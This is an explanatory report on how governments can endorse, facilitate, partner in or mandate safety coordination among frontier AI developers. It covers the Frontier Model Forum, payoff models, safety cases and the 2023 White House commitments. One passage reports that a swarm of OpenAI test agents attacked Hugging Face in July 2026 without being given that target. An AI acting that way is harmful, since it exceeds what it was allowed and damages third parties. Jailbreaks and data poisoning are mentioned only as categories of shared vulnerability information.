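# Government roles in AI safety coordination among developers: from endorsing to mandating, and how public funding shapes them

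## Why do competing AI developers coordinate on safety, and why might they need a government?

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also make safety arrangements with one another. They sign common pledges and warn each other about dangerous flaws, and in the autumn of 2026 they began to talk openly about slowing down together. Developer-led coordination means safety arrangements between competing frontier developers in which the developers do most of the designing or most of the work. A scheme is any single arrangement of this kind, such as a pledge, an information-sharing agreement or a joint testing programme.

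Governments can endorse a scheme for coordinating on AI safety, make it easier, join it or make it compulsory, and they can pay none, some or all of its cost. Whether any of this is worth doing depends on how much companies coordinate on their own and what stops them from doing more.

### The forms coordination takes

Shared commitments are the most public form of coordination. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The government provided the occasion for the accord, which is voluntary and leaves the companies to police themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in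 place by 31 January 2027.

The clearest example of information sharing is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum also works on common standards. Its *Publications* page lists technical reports, beginning in April 2025, on testing models for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. These reports describe emerging practice and are not binding.

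Joint testing is rarer. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs as saying that by September 2026 the company had been working on safety with both Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. That description is broader and vaguer than joint testing.

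An agreed slowdown has so far been only a proposal. The closest step came on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were still arguing for shared limits, so nobody had yet agreed on any.

### The Frontier Model Forum

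Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 (statement reproduced in Longterm Wiki, 2023). It is a member-funded non-profit that identifies best practices, supports standards, promotes research (partly through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund) and passes information between companies, government, academia and civil society. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

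The Frontier Model Forum's current membership is slightly unclear. In mid-2025 its *Membership* page listed six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August 2026 its home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, showed only the four founders, although its list of announcements records no departure. Neither membership list includes Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

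To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety, have review processes that could delay or suspend a launch, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

The March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

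- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or data poisoning (planting harmful material in what a model learns from).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including who might attack and by what route.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in offensive hacking, or in acting autonomously.

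A company gives away little when it warns a rival about a jailbreak, and the rival may later return the favour. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is more awkward, because a developer that describes what its newest model can do also tells competitors how far ahead it is. The agreement covers only information, and none of its categories includes a duty to hold a model back. Developers have much more to lose from holding back a model than from sharing information.

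### The collective action problem

In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark explained that companies might all prefer a market in which everyone releases only safe systems, yet each may cut its testing short for fear that a less careful rival will reach the market first. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, make the same point about today's industry. Any of the leading companies could slow down tomorrow, but competition has driven much of their progress, so the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation.

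A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Five developers (*n* = 5) each decide whether to adopt a safety measure. Adopting it costs the adopter *c* = 10 and gives every developer, including the adopter, a benefit of *b* = 3, for example by reducing accidents that would damage trust in the whole industry.

| Developers that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter |
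|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If all five developers adopt, each gains 5. But adopting always leaves a developer 7 worse off than staying out, however many rivals have already adopted. Its payoff falls from 0 to −7 if it adopts first, and from 12 to 5 if it adopts last. So all five stay out and get nothing. The same happens whenever *b* is smaller than *c* but *n* times *b* is larger than *c*.

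A voluntary scheme with no power over outsiders can work, but only by a small margin. In the row for four adopters, four of the five developers could make a pact and come out ahead by 2 each, while the fifth gains 12 for doing nothing. If one of the four then leaves, the remaining three each lose 1 and have no reason to continue.

Governments can change the sum that each company does. Let *r* be the reputational reward for adopting, *q* the chance that an inspector catches a developer that has not adopted, *F* the penalty, and *s* the public share, which is the fraction of the cost that government pays. A developer then adopts if

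*b* + *r* + *qF* ≥ (1 − *s*)*c*

The benefits from rivals' adoption do not appear because the developer receives them whatever it does. With no reputational reward, the adopter's cost of 10 exceeds its own benefit of 3, leaving a gap of 7. A public share of 70% closes the gap by cutting the cost to 3. A 10% chance of a penalty of 70 also closes it, since the expected penalty is 7. Either measure leaves the developer indifferent, so a real government would want a margin. Smaller measures can also be combined. A public share of 30% cuts the cost to 7, which equals the sum of the developer's own benefit of 3, a reputational reward of 1 and an expected penalty of 3 (a 10% chance of a penalty of 30).

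The subsidy and the penalty differ in who pays. The 70% subsidy costs the public a total of 35 for the five developers. Under the penalty, the companies pay no fines if they all comply, but someone has to fund the inspections that keep the chance of detection at 10%. If that chance falls to 1%, the penalty has to rise to 700.

Reputation might lead developers to adopt some safety practices without government involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that this effect is strong. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practices. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". Anthropic offers a rough test of the effect, because it delayed the pretraining (the longest and most expensive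 stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it also moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

With *r* at zero, no developer in the model would do that. Perhaps the reward is real, or perhaps Anthropic values safety for its own sake. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems, because smaller-scale research continued. But Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei himself calls six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. One company's account of its own conduct is not enough to determine *r*.

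The model includes only benefits to developers, although most of the people a dangerous system could harm are outside the industry. A measure could therefore be worth having even if it left developers as a group worse off. The model also assumes that developers are identical and decide only once, whereas real developers deal with each other for years. Finally, it assumes that the government can see what developers do, makes no mistakes and has authority over all of them, but a developer in another country may escape the penalty.

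Treating the cost as fixed is probably the most consequential simplification. Much of what a company loses by being careful is ground lost to rivals, and that loss disappears if everyone is careful at once. Suppose it accounts for 8 of the 10. When all five developers adopt, each developer's cost falls to 2 and it ends up with 13. A developer that stays out while the other four adopt gets 12, provided that staying out wins it no new lead over them. Under that proviso, nobody wants to leave the scheme once everyone has joined, but nobody wants to go first. Each company needs confidence that the others are complying more than it needs a subsidy or a threat.

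OpenAI's 2019 analysis listed trust first among the factors that help cooperation. Trust matters in this version of the model but not in the original, where a developer does best by staying out even if it is certain its rivals will cooperate. Which version is more realistic depends on how much a developer can gain by defecting alone, and nobody has good figures for that.

### What developers asked of governments in 2026

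In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) states that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month, including those of Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a Google vice-president for AI safety. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis and had since co-founded Anthropic, also signed.

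Their request was narrower than the title suggests. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down if needed, not for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

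Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had given them that target. His plan had three steps:

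- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He wrote of the second step that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He presumably meant that antitrust law is the obstacle. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

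He also made the argument about the fifth developer, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, because laws take time.

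President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. The voluntary Accord followed at the end of September. On 30 November, after eleven weeks without a new law, several companies tried again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, collects their statements. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

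Amodei's second essay, published the same day, was the most specific. He proposed that US law should require:

- risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, as well as before commercial release;
- tests and audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, with a regulator able to block a release;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
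- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

One pair of numbers in these proposals fits the collective action problem neatly. Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research on the capabilities of later ones. The pause that Amodei suggested for legislation was 60 to 90 days, or roughly four to six times as long. A company that expects its rivals to face the same rule can afford to accept a much stricter one. (It is also true that the 14-day wait is an experiment, and that the company may lengthen it.)

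### The case for private governance

Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, argue for a small government role, with industries defining their own best practices. Companies can adopt and revise voluntary rules much faster than a legislature can pass a statute, and the rules can apply across borders without a treaty. Hemphill and Longstreet wrote when GPT-4 was new and judged that no existing AI posed an existential threat, so a mistake would do less harm. They concede that voluntary rules lack effective enforcement and must rely on incentives, and they cite research suggesting that the most promising approach combines industry rule-making with government oversight.

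A more recent version comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) assume that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They argue that large customers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could write safety criteria into their purchasing and their checks on companies under existing law. In terms of the inequality, this would raise the reward for adopting without public money or penalties. The paper's literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises support the claim that these steps are feasible, but they cannot show how much the steps would change a developer's behaviour.

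Companies in other industries have sometimes cooperated on safety and sometimes let competition undermine it. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear companies created and funded a private regulator, INPO, which evaluates plants and shares its findings within the industry. OpenAI's 2019 analysis cites INPO as an example of cooperation motivated by a shared downside, though INPO has always worked alongside a federal regulator with legal powers. By contrast, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes Boeing's decision to hide the 737 Max's limitations to pressure to catch up with Airbus.

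Other critics distrust the request for regulation because of who is making it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a constraint that Anthropic has already accepted becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture, because big labs can absorb fixed costs that small companies cannot. One such cost, according to The American Conservative, is the $1 billion that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture over five years to act as an evaluator.

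The model can represent Sacks's objection. Suppose one of the five developers is small and has less to lose from an industry-wide scandal, so it gains only 1 from each adoption while its cost stays at 10. If the law makes all five adopt, the four large companies still gain 5 each, but the small one loses 5. That is a reason to scale duties to a company's size or to pay part of a small company's costs, but it does not show that the large companies invented the problem.

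Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Exempting small developers would not satisfy everyone either, because a law confined to the largest companies would not cover smaller models. Safety advocates have long warned about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

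## What roles can a government take, from endorsing to mandating?

A government has several options between leaving developers to police themselves and legislating for them. The usual names for these options come from research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which concerns what companies owe their workers, communities and the environment. *Public Sector Roles in Strengthening Corporate Social Responsibility* (Fox, Ward and Howard, 2002), a study for the World Bank, sorted them into four roles: mandating, facilitating, partnering and endorsing.

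### The original four roles

The World Bank was advising governments in developing countries on how to encourage responsible business, and Fox and his co-authors wanted a simple way to sort what governments already did. They defined the roles as follows:

- Mandating means setting minimum standards for business in law. The instruments are legislation, inspectorates, and legal or fiscal penalties and rewards. A limit on emissions from a certain kind of factory is one example.
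- Facilitating means enabling companies to act, or giving them a reason to, while government stays in a supporting position. The instruments include enabling laws, incentives, training, funding and publicity campaigns.
- Partnering means combining public resources with those of companies and civil society. In 1998 Norway set up a consultative body on human rights abroad in which businesses, unions, campaigners, researchers and officials sat together, with the foreign ministry as secretariat.
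- Endorsing means political support and praise. Taiwan's environment agency has given an annual Green Business Award since 1992, and the winners meet the president.

A government can pursue the same aim through any of these roles. For example, to get more companies to publish sustainability reports, it can pass a law requiring them, write guidelines on their content, join companies and campaigners developing such guidelines, or commend companies that already report.

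Many scholars define corporate social responsibility (CSR) as what companies do beyond their legal obligations, which would exclude government mandates. Fox and colleagues rejected that definition because voluntary practices can become legal minimums over time. AI companies have begun to ask for such a shift. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for binding national rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

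Fox et al. call their classification neutral, meaning that it doesn't favor any one kind of government action. They decline to advise countries on how to choose, because the answer depends on local circumstances. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Public Sector Roles in Strengthening Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ward (2004) concedes that understanding the four roles is not enough to guide a decision. Ward also raises the possibility of a fifth role, demonstrating, although endorsing already included leading by example.

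### Why funding needs its own measure

Fox and colleagues list funding under facilitating, which fits cases like Thailand's labour ministry setting aside about $5 million to train its own staff and local industry in voluntary labour standards. But governments also spend money in other roles. South Africa's government leads and funds a partnership, the National Economic Development and Labor Council, where government, business, unions and community groups negotiate over policy. Mandates need inspectors, whom either taxpayers or companies have to pay.

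Facilitating can also cost the public almost nothing, as with a law that lets rival developers share safety information without fear of an antitrust case. Such a law may still matter a great deal to the developers. If "facilitating" covers both that law and a grant for a scheme's entire budget, readers learn very little about either from the label. Roles are also categories, while funding can be any amount from nothing to the full cost.

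A government that only endorses a scheme pays about 0% of its cost, because paying a noticeable part would go beyond endorsement. In the other three roles, it can pay any share.

### Later versions

Gond, Kang and Moon (2011), in *The government of self-regulation*, compared CSR in Western Europe and East Asia and arrived at five arrangements. They distinguished them by who holds power over the content of companies' initiatives and over the process of carrying them out:

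- In self-government, companies decide for themselves while government carries on separately.
- In facilitated CSR, government offers speeches, awards, subsidies or purchasing preferences, but companies remain the main drivers.
- In a partnership, both sides contribute. Government tends to have little influence over the content and a lot over the process.
- In mandated CSR, government controls outcomes or disclosure, and companies have the least influence.
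- In the fifth arrangement, business acts as a form of government, taking on public functions that the state cannot or does not perform.

Self-government is the natural baseline for AI. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and no government needed to be involved. Companies are just as free when they act as a form of government, but then they are filling a gap left by the state. A developer arguably does this when it decides alone how much risk of mass casualties the public should bear, since public regulators make that judgement for nuclear plants.

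Gond and colleagues put endorsement and subsidies together under facilitation, but a minister's praise and a large research grant are very different things to a developer. The original four roles keep them separate.

Knudsen and Moon (2017), in *National Government and International Corporate Social Responsibility*, used the same four roles to code the policies of 22 European countries from 2000 to 2011. They rated endorsing as low in regulatory strength, facilitating and partnering as medium, and mandating as high. The ratings reflect what a government puts in (words for endorsing, money and staff for facilitating and partnering, and legal authority for mandating) and do not measure how much companies change.

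Knudsen and Moon also distinguish direct support for a scheme from policies that tackle the same problem in another way. The British government directly supported the Ethical Trading Initiative, which works on labour conditions in supply chains. After the Rana Plaza disaster in Bangladesh, Western governments also helped such schemes indirectly by trying to shape the regulation of the country's garment industry. In AI, California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that, The Business Times reported, set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The bills may make it easier for developers that have promised outside evaluation to find a credible evaluator, though they do not support any particular agreement between developers.

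Knudsen and Moon's version leaves out any policy that sets both requirements and penalties. They call such a policy command-and-control regulation, not CSR policy. That is reasonable in a study of what companies do with their discretion, but it does not suit AI, because it would exclude a binding safety law, the kind of law some developers are requesting.

### A test for classifying a scheme

The four works disagree about where several common instruments belong.

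| Instrument | Fox and colleagues | Ward | Gond and colleagues | Knudsen and Moon | By the test below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and awards | Endorsing | Endorsing | Facilitating | Endorsing | Endorsing |
| Public purchasing | Facilitating and endorsing | Endorsing | Facilitating | Facilitating | Facilitating, if it favours participants |
| Legal duty to disclose | Mandating and facilitating | Facilitating | Mandating | Mandating | Mandating, if refusal brings a penalty |

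Four questions settle most cases. Take them in order and stop at the first yes.

1. Does the law oblige developers to join, to behave in a certain way or to disclose something, with a penalty for refusing? If so, government is mandating.
2. Does government take part as a continuing member, contributing staff, expertise, information or facilities? If so, it is partnering.
3. Has government changed the scheme's costs or legal conditions, for example through permission, guidance, incentives or bringing the companies together? If so, it is facilitating.
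4. Has government only lent its name? If so, it is endorsing.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the arrangement is self-government. The order of the questions matters because stronger roles tend to include weaker ones. Knudsen and Moon observe that a partnership usually presupposes endorsement and some facilitation. The test therefore identifies the strongest role a government plays, which may not be its only one.

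Disclosure is the most contested instrument. A British amendment to the 1995 Pensions Act required pension funds to disclose whether they considered social, environmental and ethical issues, but did not require them to consider those issues. Fox and his co-authors treat this as facilitating because the funds could still invest as they liked. By the test it is mandating, though it mandates only disclosure. According to Gond and colleagues, the funds worried about their reputations and began to report on the CSR policies of companies they invested in, which pushed the companies to publish more as well.

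The White House Accord is another borderline case. It is voluntary, so the government is not mandating. Its role counts as facilitating because it brought the companies together. Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026, but one meeting does not make the government a continuing member. The role would become partnering if officials began to take a regular part in checking the companies' internal controls.

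Threats of legislation are harder to classify. Fox and colleagues point out that companies sometimes join a partnership because they expect legislation if it fails. The test is based on what a government has already done, so a threat does not turn a partnership into a mandate. The threat can still change behaviour, so a description of the scheme should mention it.

A voluntary promise can also gain legal force without any law about the scheme. Under a 2005 European directive, a company that breaks its own code of conduct may, in restricted circumstances, be guilty of a misleading commercial practice. Adopting a code remains voluntary because the legal duty is only to avoid misleading people.

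### Safety cases in all four roles

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases, and in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) work out what one might look like for a frontier model.

The developer starts with an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. It then argues that the system meets the objective, perhaps because the model is not capable of causing that much harm. The evidence might include test results and reports from outsiders who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Finally, the developer states the scope, or the conditions in which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and how much later improvement the safety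 case allows for. A reviewer looks for gaps, and a body such as the company's board or a regulator decides whether to go ahead.

Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports this. Critics have long argued that a poor safety case can give false assurance.

OpenAI has started to write safety cases without being legally required to. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company writes explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) that it expects to increase capability significantly. He also said that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), however, describes full safety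 cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Coordination requires more than one company. Suppose several developers agree to use a common format for their safety cases and to have them reviewed before each major training run.

A government that endorsed this scheme would urge developers to write safety cases and praise those that did. Writing the safety cases would cost developers as much as before, and the same people would review them. The developers' only new reason to take part would be the effect on their reputations.

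Buhl and colleagues mostly recommend that governments take a facilitating role. Governments could convene discussions, publish guidance, support independent auditors, and fund research into templates so that developers don't each have to invent their own. They could also provide a secure platform for receiving safety cases, which often contain trade secrets. Developers would still choose their reviewers and make the final decision.

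Government would have to join in the reviewing to become a partner. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, could assign permanent staff to read each safety case, repeat some of the tests and point out flaws in the argument. Buhl and her co-authors suggest that review bodies might start as advisers and gain decision-making powers later. Government remains a partner as long as the developer can overrule its advice.

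Mandating could take several forms. In the mildest, developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot block a release, which would let officials gain experience before they take on more power. Such a law would need a penalty for failing to submit, or compliance would in effect be voluntary. A stricter law would require approval in advance, as licensing regulators do for nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways. A third option is to let developers release without approval, then use their safety cases afterwards to judge whether they were negligent.

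Even under a licensing law, developers would choose the argument and evidence in their safety cases. If the law instead prescribed particular tests, government would make more of those choices. Developers usually know more than government about their own systems, which is a reason to prefer safety cases, but approval then depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Buhl et al. conclude from other industries that safety cases fail without a capable reviewer.

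The state of the science also affects which role is realistic. In 2024 Buhl and her co-authors expected early safety cases to argue that models lacked dangerous capabilities, which developers could test for. Once models have those capabilities, a developer must argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse what it can do, and there were no well-established methods for showing either. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, so the company seems to have reached the stage where it needs these harder arguments. A regulator that had to approve such arguments now would have no settled standard to judge them by. A government acting as a partner could help develop one first, although developers might ignore its advice in the meantime.

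### Are the roles a ladder?

Knudsen and Moon rate facilitating and partnering at the same level, so their ratings only partly support ranking the roles from endorsing at the bottom to mandating at the top.

A government can also take several roles at once, such as partner and lawmaker. Brazil's government did both in 1995, when it agreed with industry associations and trade unions on compulsory rules for handling benzene, a hazardous chemical. Workers had equal representation on the national commission that monitored compliance.

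A mandate does not always bind companies more tightly than a partnership does. Denmark's original law on non-financial reporting applied only to companies above a certain turnover and, according to Knudsen and Moon, required them to report on their corporate social responsibility (CSR) only if they claimed to do any. The law may have prompted some companies to ask why they did no CSR, but it did not make them start.

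The roles differ in which terms they change in the collective action model's inequality, *b* + *r* + *qF* ≥ (1 − *s*)*c*. Endorsing mainly raises *r*, the reputational reward. Facilitating can lower *c*, the cost, and public funding raises *s*, the public share of that cost. Partnering can do all three and may also reassure each developer that its rivals are complying. Mandating adds *qF*, the expected penalty.

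Take a developer with a cost of 10 and a benefit to itself of 3. A weak law that carries a 5% chance of a penalty of 20 adds an expected penalty of 1. The left side comes to 4, so the developer stays out. Now suppose that there is no law, but government staff do half the work and membership brings a reputational reward of 3. The developer's cost falls to 5 while the left side rises to 6, so it joins. (These numbers are invented. They show that the order can reverse, not that it usually does.)

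Another difference is that a law, unlike a partnership, can influence a developer that cares little about its reputation and does not want the government's help, as long as the expected penalty is large enough.

Governments move between roles in both directions. South Africa's parliament amended company law to reflect parts of a 1994 corporate governance code that began as a private initiative. Gond and colleagues found that Britain moved from self-government towards more government-led forms of CSR, while many countries in continental Europe moved the other way. Both drew closer to partnership and facilitation. The regulatory pyramid, in which a regulator escalates only when milder measures fail, does treat government action as a series of steps, but it is a guide to choosing a response, not a way to classify one.

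### Working through intermediaries

Governments often support an intermediary, such as an industry association or a standards organisation, which then tries to change what companies do. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, scholars of international relations, call this orchestration. Their work deals mainly with international organisations, which Knudsen and Moon describe as regulating problems either directly or through intermediaries. National governments do something similar. Britain, for example, supported Business in the Community, an association that promoted corporate social responsibility among companies.

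Orchestration describes how a government acts, so it can be combined with different roles. A government could endorse the Frontier Model Forum by praising it, facilitate its work by paying for research, or partner with it by sending staff to its working groups. It could not compel developers through the Forum, because the Forum has no legal power over them unless a law grants it.

Intermediaries can obscure a government's role. If developers deal only with a private auditor but the government pays most of the auditor's budget, the arrangement looks like self-government to the developers, even though the government is facilitating it. The decision test should therefore cover the intermediary as well as the developers, and the public share should include money that passes through the intermediary.

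### A three-part description

Assigning a government a single role also hides changes over time. A government can help launch a scheme and then leave it alone, or get involved years after others founded it. Knudsen and Moon distinguish support at a scheme's inception from support for its operations, and one-off help from a continuing commitment. A description of a scheme can therefore have three parts: the government's role at inception, its role in implementation, and the public share of funding.

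No published work appears to combine government roles, phases and the public share of funding for AI. The roles come from Fox and his co-authors, and the phases come from Knudsen and Moon. The public share measures funding separately instead of counting it as part of facilitating.

| Scheme | Role at inception | Role in implementation | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | None | None | 0%, since members fund the Forum |
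| White House Accord | Facilitating | Facilitating so far | Probably near 0%, since companies hire their own auditors |
| Brazil's benzene agreement | Partnering | Mandating and partnering | Unknown |
| Safety-case scheme (invented) | Endorsing | Partnering | 20% |

The last figure assumes that five developers each spend $8 million a year on writing safety cases, while an AI safety institute contributes reviewers and computing worth $10 million. The total is $50 million, and government pays a fifth of it.

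The public share depends on which costs are counted. If waiting for reviews also costs each developer $20 million a year in lost business, the scheme's full cost is $150 million and the public share drops to about 7%. Lost business is hard to measure, and developers have a reason to exaggerate it when they ask for public money. The simplest rule is to calculate the public share from direct spending and in-kind contributions, and to report any estimate of the cost of delay separately.

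## What does government endorsement of voluntary commitments achieve?

Governments rarely just endorse a scheme. Officials usually invite companies to a meeting before asking them to sign, which already counts as facilitating. The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord of 2026 all began with such meetings. But none of the three gave developers money, changed the law or created a penalty, so whatever they achieved came almost entirely from political backing.

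### How political backing could change behaviour

A company that signs a pledge beside a president improves its reputation with customers, investors and recruits. In the collective action model, this publicity raises *r*, the reputational reward. But the company receives much of that reward on the day it signs. The burden of compliance comes later, and outsiders may never learn whether the company complied.

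Suppose a company earns a reward *r* only if people can see that it kept its word, which happens with probability *v*. The reward is then worth *vr* on average. A developer in the model needs 7 to cover the difference between its cost of 10 and its own benefit of 3. A reward of 7 is enough if everyone can see compliance, but it has to be 28 if outsiders can tell only a quarter of the time.

A public record can raise *v* because journalists, researchers and legislators can compare a company's conduct with its written promise. They can't do much with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously, and only a little more with a vague written promise.

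A pledge can also act as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Developers may agree that they should test models for dangerous abilities but disagree about which tests to run and who should see the results. A government-backed text gives them one set of terms. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing the 2026 Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". A focal point helps most when companies lose little by being careful as long as they are all careful at once, because each then mainly needs to know what the others will do.

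Finally, companies may regulate themselves because they expect the state to legislate if they don't. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, call this the "shadow of hierarchy". Developers had reason to expect legislation when they made the 2023 commitments. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that American developers made them after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House.

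The threat of a law may give an industry as a whole enough reason to adopt a voluntary measure without giving any single developer enough reason. Let *L* be how much more a law would cost a developer than the voluntary measure, and let *d* be how much that developer's refusal raises the chance of a law. The threat adds *dL* to the developer's reasons for adopting. If *L* is 20, its refusal has to raise the chance of a law by 35 percentage points to close the gap of 7. If Congress would hardly notice one missing company and the chance rises by only 5 points, the threat adds only 1. Each developer can then leave it to the others to keep Congress satisfied, which is the original collective action problem.

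The threat of legislation also works only if companies dislike the law. Anthropic and OpenAI spent autumn 2026 asking for binding rules that would cover their rivals too. For them, *L* may be close to zero or even negative, in which case the prospect of legislation gives them no reason to keep a voluntary promise.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

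- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with other companies and governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images;
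- to report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety;
- to research risks to society;
- to put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it might never have bound a company behind the frontier. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

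The government set up no monitoring and no penalties. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough check so far. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

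The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple bottom with 13.3%. Companies that signed earlier did better on average:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 (7 companies) | 69.0% |
| Signed September 2023 (8 companies) | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members (6 companies) | 74.4% |
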